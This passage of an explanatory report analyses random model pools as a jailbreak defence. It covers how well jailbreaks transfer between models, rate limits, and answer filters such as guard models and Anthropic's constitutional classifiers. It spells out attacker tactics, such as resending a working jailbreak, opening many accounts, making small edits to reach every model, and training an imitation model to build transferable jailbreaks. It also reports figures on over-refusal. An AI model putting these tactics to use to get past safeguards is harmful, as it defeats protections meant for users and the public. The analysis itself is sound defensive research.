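But a fixed defence also has a weakness, because an attacker can study it and design an attack to fit. To see how much this matters, Lucas and colleagues made fixed versions of three random defences and attacked both the fixed and random versions with full knowledge of how they worked.

- With randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each decision used about five noisy copies.
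- The second defence adds noise to a picture and then adjusts it to look more natural, which should remove the attacker's changes. Its two versions performed almost identically.
- DiffPure also adds noise, but cleans the picture with an image-generating model. The random version classified 88% of attacked pictures correctly and the fixed version only 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three were enough to match the original.

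Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the protection comes from the cleaning and voting, and advised designers to avoid randomness where possible. DiffPure's loss of 21 points doesn't fit their broader claim that robustness stays the same when the randomness is held fixed. It may be that the attacker could tailor the changes to a single noise pattern. Or the random noise may only have confused the attack algorithm, in which case the 88% figure overstates the original defence's robustness. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

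Choosing a model at random has one clear advantage against an attacker who can only send inputs and read the results. When the attacker revises a jailbreak by trial and error, a refusal is a less reliable sign of whether the last change helped, because a different model may have answered. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness hinders this kind of search. Randomness does nothing against an attacker who already has a prompt that works on one of the models and only needs to resend it.

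The formula also simplifies how chatbots behave, because a single model can give different answers to the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. A persistent attacker can therefore benefit from chance even without a pool. Success also doesn't always approach 100%. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the share of goals that attacks achieved on one hardened version of Llama 2 levelled off at 58% after thousands of attempts.

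### Limiting attempts or changing the model less often

A service can block users after a few suspicious messages. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, studied this using 279,000 attacks from an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. They measured the share of attackers who never succeed separately from the share of ordinary users who finish a session without being blocked, since a defence can stop more attackers by blocking more ordinary users. They found that defences that consider earlier messages in a session can improve the balance between the two.

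For a pool of eight models, the limit on attempts would have to be very strict, because an attacker with a prompt that defeats one model has a 33% chance of success within three attempts. The limit can be looser with other defences. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a prompt-injection contest in which successful teams first made an average of 89 to 506 failed submissions, depending on the detector they faced. The number varied widely between teams, but these averages are far above the eight attempts an attacker needs on average against the pool.

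Strict limits affect people who have long conversations most. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. In a conversation of 50 messages, a service that blocks the user at the first flag would cut off about 40% of innocent users. Waiting for the third flag would reduce this to 1.4% but give an attacker more attempts. The service can also only count the attempts it recognises, and an attacker can open another account.

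Another remedy is to secretly assign each user to one model permanently. Resending the same jailbreak then doesn't help, because it works for one user in eight and fails for the other seven however often they try. Conversations stay consistent, since the same model writes every reply. However, an attacker who opens 20 accounts is back to a 93% chance of success. An attacker with one account can also study a model that never changes, the situation in which DiffPure lost robustness. Innocent users assigned to a model that over-refuses are stuck with it too.

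The service could instead tie the choice to the prompt, so that the same text always goes to the same model. A keyed hash can do this by combining the text with a secret number to produce a value that looks random but is always the same for that text. If the hash used no secret, an attacker who knew the method could work out in advance which model would receive each prompt. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) recommends a secret key for a related defence for the same reason.

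With this method, changing a comma produces a new hash and therefore a new draw, so an attacker whose jailbreak survives small edits can use them to try every model in the pool. Grouping prompts by meaning would prevent this, but it requires a component that reliably recognises rewordings, and attackers would try to fool that too. In a conversation, the service also has to decide what to hash. The model can change with every turn if the service hashes the latest message, but stays the same throughout if it hashes the first.

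Drawing several models in advance and taking a vote among them every time reduces the risk of a single bad draw. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a classifier built this way performs nearly as well under attack as the original randomised classifier, if the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of possible changes available to the attacker. Voting is harder with several chatbots because their free-form answers are not as easy to count as a classifier's outputs.

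A compromise is to choose a model at random at the start of each session. An attacker then has to start a new session to get a new draw, which slows repeated attempts and lets the service count the draws. The formula stays the same, except that N is now the number of sessions, so this helps only if the service limits how many sessions a person can open.

Long conversations also let attackers adapt to the model's replies. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes multi-turn attacks as a series of decisions about how to use earlier replies, when to retry and when to change direction. Keeping the same model for the session gives the attacker consistent feedback for these decisions. Changing the model at every turn makes the feedback less reliable but gives the attacker more chances to reach the weakest model. With eight equally likely models, the attacker has a 74% chance of reaching the weakest one at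 least once in ten turns.

The effect of changing models at every turn depends on how many consecutive replies the attack needs from the weak model. If one is enough, changing at every turn helps the attacker. If the attack needs three, the chance that any given run of three turns goes to that model is 1 in 512. Okhravi and colleagues found a similar difference for applications that migrate between platforms.

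Changing models frequently can make a chatbot worse for ordinary users. A new model may refuse to continue a task that another began, or contradict advice given two messages earlier. It also has to process the whole conversation again, because it can't reuse another model's internal calculations. The problem is worse for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) warns that the unpredictability of moving-target defences can make agents much less reliable.

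### Varying the settings of one model

The *FlexLLM* defence by Chen, Guo and Yan uses a single model and varies its word-choice settings and length limits. It starts with 3,990 combinations of these, far more than eight, but many may behave in much the same way.

Their experiments offer a rare comparison of random and careful selection. They tested the uncensored Llama 2 model with random settings, with fixed settings, and with the full method, which weights settings by performance and keeps system prompts that resisted attack. The PAIR attack succeeded 66% of the time with random settings, 64% with fixed settings and 32% with the full method. The test used 50 harmful requests, so the gap between random and fixed settings is one request. Averaged over all four attacks, the success rates were 49%, 50.5% and 14.5%, respectively.

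Randomness by itself therefore made almost no difference. The improvement came from better settings, better system prompts or both, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Oddly, the undefended model's average rate was only 33%, well below the rates with random or fixed settings.

The published rule for weighting the settings works against the method's stated aim. The system tries each combination on harmful prompts and counts how many answers contain "I'm sorry". The weight is:

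weight = 1 ÷ (number of refusals + 1)

A combination that refused 49 harmful prompts would have a weight of 1/50, while one that refused 4 would have a weight of 1/5 and be ten times as likely to be used. This rule favours the combinations that refused least, even though the defence is supposed to make the model refuse jailbreaks. Either the experiments used a different rule from the one in the paper, or the benefit came from something else, perhaps the system prompts.

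The results also differ between tables. In one table, the success rates of the four attacks on the uncensored model are 0.32 for PAIR, 0.10 for AutoDAN, 0.16 for GCG and 0 for DeepInception. Another table has the same four numbers in a different order, with 0.16 for PAIR and 0.32 for DeepInception. DeepInception's success rate on the Falcon model is 0 in one table and 0.10 in another. The average for the uncensored model is the same in both tables, but the figures for individual attacks are unreliable.

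Two further claims are weaker than they look. Chen, Guo and Yan report cutting attack success from 74% to 0%, but the 74% is the attack's success rate against a rival defence, and its rate against the undefended model was 10%. They also tested attacks that tell the model to avoid the refusal phrase the system looks for, and reported no successes on the standard Llama 2 chat model, but the ordinary versions of those attacks had already failed on that model without any defence.

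### Tests on newer models

All five models in the *FlexLLM* experiments date from 2023. Researchers have since tested other random defences, but these change the prompt rather than the model.

SmoothLLM, the best known of these defences, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and combines the model's responses (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025). It exploits the fact that one family of jailbreaks often stops working when a few characters change. Its original guarantee assumed that such a jailbreak always fails once enough characters change.

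Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found this too optimistic in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. As they changed more characters, attack success fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero, at about 4% on one fitted curve. They used two models from 2023 and an attacker who could not adapt to the random changes, so even these results may overstate how well the defence works. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), SmoothLLM was largely ineffective against a newer attack.

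A second defence, against prompt injection, places random markers around the user's text so that the model can distinguish it from the operator's instructions. The markers change with each request, so an attacker can't easily imitate them. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) introduced the method and reported that it stopped over 98% of attacks. That version picked its markers from a fixed list of 84.

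Dorzhiev and Liu replaced the list with newly generated markers for every request, so there were far too many possibilities to guess. On Llama-3.3-70B, this cut the success rate of one attack from 88% to 38% over 100 attempts. On the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell only from 45% to 38%, which could be chance. The attack still worked on both models, presumably because it didn't depend on guessing the markers. Similarly, choosing a model at random wouldn't stop a jailbreak that works on every model in the pool.

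## Do different models fail on the same adversarial prompts?

A pool helps only if its models fail on different prompts. Co-failure is the failure of several models on the same input, and for two models its rate is:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of prompts on which the first and second models fail. The correlation ρ is 0 if the models fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same prompts.

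Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 20% of a list of jailbreaks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the list, or 4%. If the correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.5, both fail on 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12 of the list, or 12%. A jailbreak that works on the first model then has a 60% chance of working on the second, compared with 20% if the failures were independent.

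For that 4% or 12% of jailbreaks, a system that asks both models and filters their answers has no safe answer to return. Choosing a model at random, without a filter, gives harmful answers to 20% of the list in both cases, but high co-failure helps an attacker who can choose the prompt. The formula also applies to over-refusal, since a pool can't help someone whose harmless question every model refuses.

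### What N-version programming taught engineers

Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions' outputs should hide a mistake in any one of them. This was expected to improve reliability because engineers assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system from one specification, without discussing the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

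Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if they failed independently, as calculated in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

In one pair, a program from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from Irvine failed on 936. If they had failed independently, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they did so on 325. By the formula above, their correlation was only 0.22. When failures are rare, a weak correlation can account for nearly all the joint failures, so a low ρ should not reassure the operators of a service whose models seldom fail.

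About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles as if that were the same as comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of the mathematics, and found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain them.

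Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion applied to one programming task, and it was only that several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs, from several agent systems and in all three languages, contained the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

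Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. However, 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own, and any group with at least two of those always has a correct majority. Such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844, so most of the perfect records came from having good programs, any one of which would have done as well alone.

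### Shared mistakes on ordinary questions

Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had more options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

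When two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They leave out how often both are wrong, which matters more for a pool's resistance to jailbreaks because two answers can both be harmful without being similar.

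Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often models fail together. A system that always returns one of its models' answers can't be right on a question that every model gets wrong. If β is the share of such questions, the system's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, however it chooses among the answers.

Josef Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. The best single model solved 83.6% of the problems, and 94.8% were solved by at least one model. Always picking a model that could solve the problem, where one existed, could have gained 11.2 percentage points over the best model. All 67 models failed on the other 17 problems, which puts β, the rate at which every model fails together, at 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%.

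The question format also mattered. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were ten that no model got right. In a large pool, some model will often guess the right option, but free-form questions give no options to guess from. Chatbots mostly write free-form answers, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model in a pool fails.

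For jailbreaks, the ceiling limits how often a pool can supply a safe answer. The system can be safe more often than that because it can abstain (return no answer) when no candidate passes its test.

### Why comparing models in pairs is not enough

Researchers often summarise a pool by the average correlation between pairs of models. Josef Chen used all the pairwise correlations among the 67 models to predict how often they would all fail on the same mathematics problem. His prediction was 2.3%, less than half the actual rate. He also proved that for three or more models, pairwise figures alone cannot determine the true rate.

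A small example shows why. Models X, Y and Z each face four jailbreaks, and the table lists which models fail on each one in two cases.

| Jailbreak | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and Y | X |
| 2 | X and Z | Y |
| 3 | Y and Z | Z |
| 4 | None | X, Y and Z |

In both cases, each model fails on two of the four jailbreaks, and each pair of models fails together on one. Pairs would fail together at the same rate if failures were independent (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), so every pairwise correlation is zero. But no jailbreak defeats the whole pool in case A, while one in four does in case B.

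The gap between pairwise figures and the true rate can grow with the size of the pool. Josef Chen models this by supposing that a share π of inputs defeats every model, and that on the rest each of m models fails independently with probability a:

β = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

Suppose that π is 5% and each model fails on 20% of jailbreaks overall, which makes a about 16%. The failures of any two models then have a correlation of 0.21. All the models fail on 7.4% of jailbreaks in a pool of two, 5.4% in a pool of three and 5.0% in a pool of eight. If failures were independent, the rate for eight models would be 0.0003%. Adding models after the third hardly helps, because almost all the remaining failures come from the 5% of jailbreaks that work on every model.

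### How well jailbreaks transfer

Models may make the same mistakes in geometry or mathematics because of gaps in knowledge that have little to do with safety training, so jailbreaks need to be tested separately. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 models with downloadable weights from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests produced 10,329 prompts, and each model answered each prompt ten times. Another model scored the answers from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

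A jailbreak's strength on a model was the average of its ten scores. The jailbreak counted as successful if its highest score was at least 0.5. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a test that takes a single answer from each model can miss many joint failures.

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues used the internal numbers that each model computes as it reads a prompt. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. They then measured how far the two models' sets of links between prompts overlapped:

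similarity = links found in both models ÷ links found in either model

The more similarly two models represented prompts, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer by this measure. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so choosing models that represent prompts differently doesn't guarantee protection. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The measure reflects how well one model's results rank the jailbreaks for another, not what share of them works on both.

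The researchers then made some models more alike to see whether transfer would rise. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and mixed in the imitating model's own refusals so that it kept its safety training. In one of the three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Transfer increased in all three, both for the existing jailbreaks and for new ones built on the imitating model.

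An attacker can therefore prepare by training a practice model on harmless answers collected from a commercial chatbot, without sending the chatbot any suspicious requests. The evidence covers only three pairs and one method of building new jailbreaks.

Tests on newer models also found substantial transfer. *JailBound* (2026) built jailbreaks on a Qwen model and replayed them on models from other developers. Their average success rate ranged from 21% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 44% on a Gemma model. An attacker who builds a prompt against several models at once might do better.

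*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) replayed attacks from a public contest and found that they often transferred between models, which it interpreted as a risk of correlated failures. Contests may exaggerate transfer. Participants in a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may have inflated the measured transfer.

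### Attacks that work on only a few models

Other tests are more encouraging for pools. *APort Vault* (2026) ran every attack on 14 models, trying to make AI agents send payments their rules forbid. At three of the benchmark's levels, 83 of 2,809 attacks defeated at least one model. Of those, 43 defeated exactly one, and none defeated more than five. These 83 attacks each worked on 1.7 models on average, so a model picked at random from the 14 would have stopped them about 88% of the time.

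In the same data, the models' failures were far from independent. If every attack had been equally strong and the models had failed independently, about three attacks would have defeated two or more models, but 40 did. Attacks transferred much more widely at another level, where the prompt itself told the models to comply, and 13 attacks defeated 13 of the 14 models. *APort Vault* concludes that switching models would probably escape a known attack but give no general protection.

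The success of jailbreaks for harmful content can depend just as much on the model. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one attack almost always worked on Llama 3 and almost never on Llama 2, while another worked far better on Llama 2. A pool of models can exploit this kind of difference because each model resists an attack that works better on the other.

Often, however, one model is stronger overall. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,500 jailbreaks on leading models from four developers, using requests about cyberattacks and about weapons capable of mass casualties. An experienced tester designed 500 of the jailbreaks, and the other 1,000 were random combinations of known techniques. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject area.

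| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Since 385 and 231 total 616, at least 116 of the 500 expert jailbreaks were universal on both Grok and Gemini, though perhaps in different subject areas. The two developers had therefore left some of the same gaps. Against these jailbreaks, adding Grok or Gemini to a pool with Claude Fable 5 would only have given the attacker a weaker target. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so the two strongest models' scores of zero don't show that they would resist a determined attacker.

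### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty?

Some jailbreaks are harder to resist than others, and this alone can make models fail on the same prompts. Suppose half the prompts on a list are weak and never work, while the other half work on each of two models 40% of the time, independently. Each model fails on 20% of the list. Both fail on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of it, twice the 4% expected if their failures were independent across the whole list. The correlation between their failures is 0.25, even though they fail independently among prompts of equal strength.

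Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model, then checked whether the models still agreed more than those estimates predicted. In most cases the excess agreement shrank greatly, and in some the models agreed slightly less than predicted.

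The choice of models also affects the result. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation almost disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies. If the data include only OpenAI's models, a question that only those models get wrong looks hard for all models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement, so finding no excess agreement may mean only that the baseline was too flexible.

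The same problem arises in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and concluded that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise. But part of the correlation comes from the events themselves, because each error is the model's forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three. If an event that nobody could have foreseen happens, for example, every sensible forecast is too low.

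A chatbot's operator faces the same rate of joint failure whatever its cause, and Knight and Leveson made a similar point about their programs. The cause matters when the operator tries to improve the pool. If models fail together because they share training data, replacing one of them may help, but if the jailbreak is simply strong, another model of similar quality will probably fail too.

### Choosing models for a pool

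Using models from different developers is the easiest precaution, but it helps only modestly on ordinary tasks. The first two rows of the table give the average correlation between two models' errors. The last row gives the share of pairs of imperfect programs in which both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

| Test | Same developer or agent system | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
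| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Ron and colleagues, programs | 65% | 55% |

Kim and colleagues similarly found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the other, after controlling for accuracy and, where known, architecture. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a basic architecture added another 7.6 points. These differences are small compared with the agreement between unrelated models.

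Using models with different training data plausibly helps, but the evidence is less direct because none of these studies varied the original training data alone. The imitation experiment by Angell and colleagues comes closest, and it suggests that a pool should not combine models that learned from each other's answers. An operator may not know which models those are, as the Google and Writer pair suggests.

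The benefit of different safety methods is the least certain. Timm and colleagues show that safeguards vary greatly in strength, but they tested complete commercial services, which may combine safety training with separate filters, and didn't isolate the effect of either. Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit the way models represent prompts, which different companies' models may share. If so, models with different safety training might still fail on the same prompts. The researchers recommend safeguards outside the model instead.

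None of these choices replaces running the same jailbreaks on every candidate model and recording which jailbreaks each model resists. The results also help show whether two models meet Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition for choosing between them at random to work better than always using the stronger one. A somewhat weaker model can meet that condition if it resists the jailbreaks that defeat the stronger one, but not if it fails on all of those and others too.

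## How much depends on the filter that screens the answers?

Even a well-chosen pool of models will sometimes produce a harmful answer. The filter then determines whether the answer reaches the user, and its mistakes can matter more with a pool than with a single model.

### How filter errors change the odds

Suppose eight models respond to a jailbreak with three harmful answers, one refusal and four useful answers, the same split the word puzzle produced in the 2023 test. A system that picks one of the eight responses at random, with no filter, returns a harmful answer 37.5% of the time.

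Now add a filter that discards every refusal, passes a share m of the harmful answers and passes a share g of the useful ones. Dividing the expected number of harmful answers that remain by the expected number of all answers that remain gives:

harmful share ≈ 3m ÷ (3m + 4g)

| Harmful answers passed (m) | Useful answers passed (g) | Harmful share of returned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 43% |
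| 50% | 90% | 29% |
| 10% | 90% | 8% |
| 10% | 45% | 14% |
| 5% | 45% | 8% |

These figures run slightly high. If the filter's errors are independent, the exact values for the second and third rows are 28% and 6.4%.

A filter that only removes refusals (top row) is worse than no filter, because a refusal is at least safe. With a single model, a filter that wrongly rejects a useful answer causes only a needless refusal. With a pool of models, the same mistake makes a harmful answer more likely to be chosen, because fewer safe ones remain. In the fourth row, this nearly doubles the share of harmful answers.

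The ratio of m to g therefore matters more than how strict the filter is. If a higher threshold halves the number of answers of both kinds that pass, as in the last row, the harmful share stays at 8%, and the system has nothing to return about 8% of the time.

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between two kinds of defence that work inside a model. Some make the model refuse more of everything, which the paper calls a safety shift. Others widen the gap between how it treats harmful and harmless requests. On one set of requests with images, extra safety training raised the share of harmful requests that a 7-billion-parameter model refused from 14% to 50%, but cut the share of harmless ones it answered from 97% to 88%. Asking the model to analyse the user's intention first raised refusals of harmful requests to only 20%,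 but it also raised answers to harmless ones to 99%. Combining defences of the same kind mostly strengthened their shared effect, while mixing the two kinds gave a better balance. The study used old models and did not test separate filters, but an operator tuning a filter faces the same choice.

### The danger of discarding refusals

In the example above, the system could return one of four useful answers instead of a harmful one. A plainly harmful request may produce no useful answers. Suppose seven models refuse it and the eighth gives a harmful answer. As in the earlier three-model example, only the harmful answer can pass the filter, so the system returns it with probability m.

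A service could instead pick one of the eight models at random and put the same filter behind it. The user would then receive the harmful answer only if the service picks the one weak model and the filter misses the answer, which happens with probability m/8, where m is the filter's miss rate. If the filter misses 10% of harmful answers, the full pool returns a harmful answer 10% of the time and the single random model does so 1.25% of the time.

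The pool also gives the attacker more chances against the filter when several models comply. If k models give harmful answers, the rest refuse and the filter's errors are independent, at least one harmful answer passes with probability:

1 − (1 − m)^k

| Models that comply (k) | Ask all eight, discard refusals | One random model, same filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.75% |
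| 8 | 57% | 10% |

The table again sets m to 10%. Eight harmful answers to one request will probably resemble each other, so the filter's errors on them would be correlated. The true figures in the middle column would then lie between 10% and those shown.

Discarding refusals also makes the pool more useful to people with harmless questions. If seven models needlessly refuse such a question and one answers it well, the pool returns that answer with probability g, compared with g/8 for a model picked at random. The chance of an answer is eight times as high whether the request is harmless or harmful.

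### Treating refusals as evidence

An obvious remedy is to count the refusals before discarding them. For instance, the system could return no answer if four or more of the eight models refuse. This would stop the request that seven models refused, but not a jailbreak that most of the models obey.

In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind. A very small model writes 20 draft answers to each request, and a guard model, Llama Guard 2, reads each draft together with the request. A draft counts as a warning if the guard flags it or if the draft itself is a refusal. If more than 15% of the drafts (four or more of the 20) are warnings, the service refuses without running its main model. The user never sees the drafts, which serve only as evidence about the request.

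This reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with the same guard reading only the request. The reduction ranged from 57% for one type of attack to under 8% for another. Detecting an attack took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for a large model's full answer and then checking it could take minutes. A pool that has already collected eight answers has similar evidence without extra work.

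The service still accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same as with the guard alone. But those prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks, which models rarely refuse. Counting refusals blocks harmless requests mainly when they look dangerous.

Suppose each of eight models refuses 5% of harmless requests. If the refusals were independent, four or more models would refuse the same harmless request only 0.04% of the time. Suppose instead that one harmless request in 12 looks dangerous, and that each model independently refuses 60% of those and none of the others. Each model still refuses 5% of harmless requests overall, but four or more now refuse together on 6.9% of them, so the pool would over-refuse more often than any of its members.

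Refusals from some models are also better evidence that a prompt is harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% across 21 models. Airavata, which had the highest rate, still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful prompts. If we count every safe reply to a harmful prompt as a refusal, Airavata was only about 2.2 times as likely to refuse a harmful prompt as a harmless one (88.3% ÷ 40.7%), while Qwen-2.5-7B was about 125 times as likely. An operator should therefore give a refusal from Qwen much more weight, although these ratios come from fixed benchmark prompts and would be lower for jailbreaks.

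A gentler option is to make the filter stricter as refusals accumulate, so that a lone answer among seven refusals has to pass a harder test. Under any rule, such an answer can mean either that a jailbreak worked on one weak model or that the other seven refused a harmless question. Telling which requires reading the request and the answer, because the number of refusals is the same in both cases.

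### What a filter can detect

None of the 2023 system's three tests looks for dangerous content. The table compares them with a guard model on two difficult answers.

| Test | What it measures | Polite answer with dangerous instructions | Useful medical answer that opens with "I am sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | Rude or abusive wording | Passes | Passes |
| Refusal phrases | Wording typical of refusals | Passes | May be discarded |
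| Relevance | Fit between question and answer | Passes | Passes |
| Guard model | Content that a policy forbids | Discarded, if the guard recognises it | Passes |

A successful jailbreak usually produces an answer in the model's normal helpful tone, so a toxicity score is least likely to detect the answers that matter most.

Refusal detectors also make mistakes. In *sudoLLM* (2025), matching words such as "sorry" misclassified as a refusal a medical reply that began with sympathy and then gave advice, so the researchers had another language model judge refusals instead. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two detectors with human labels on replies to both unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Where the three human annotators agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a guard model that also recognises refusals,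 did so 96.3% of the time.

WildGuard's agreement with the majority fell to 89.5% when the comparison included replies on which the annotators disagreed. Some of these replies complied only in part, and WildGuard labelled them as refusals. A pool that used WildGuard to remove refusals might discard such answers and keep a fully compliant one, even though partial compliance is often the best response to a risky request.

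### How good are current guard models?

*RealGuard* (2026) compared how well guard models spot harmful answers. The scores are F1, in per cent, for two of the five test sets and for the average across all five, weighted by size.

| Guard model | SafeRLHF | XSTest answers | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 43.7 | 89.0 | 64.4 |
| WildGuard | 64.1 | 94.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 63.4 | 93.7 | 79.1 |
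| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 70.9 | 92.1 | 81.3 |

The choice of test set makes as much difference as the choice of guard. The guard's size seems to matter less, since the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 score of 79.2 on its strict setting. An operator can't work out m and g from these scores, because F1 combines missed harmful answers and false alarms in one number.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts, but it detected between 49% and 100% of jailbreaks, depending on the attack. If the same rates applied to the eight candidate answers in the first example, the harmful share of returned answers would range from zero to 28%, and an attacker would choose the attack that the filter detects least often.

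The false-alarm rate depends just as much on the text the guard screens. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 1.4% of ordinary instructions and 2.2% of prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found much more severe problems, with Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models blocking safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. Yet Llama Guard 2 let through 98% of the ordinary prompts in the test by Cai and colleagues. *TRACE* also found that guards had trouble with prompts that hid the harmful request in a code.

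### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best evidence on how much a strong filter can do comes from Anthropic, although it covers only one model and a narrow set of topics. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. It might, for example, permit explaining school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. They had a language model use the list to write many example requests and answers, then trained two filters on those examples. One filter screens the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through.

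Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version of its filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for extracting detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had submitted a method that answered all ten, even at half the detail of an unrestricted model. But this version would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was unusable as a product.

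Sharma and colleagues then measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the attackers' prompts:

| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and request filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

On these prompts, nearly all the protection came from the filters, and safety training made little difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to safety training, because the attackers had designed the prompts for a filtered system and often changed the meaning of the question to get past it. That probably also explains why the unprotected model's rate was so low.

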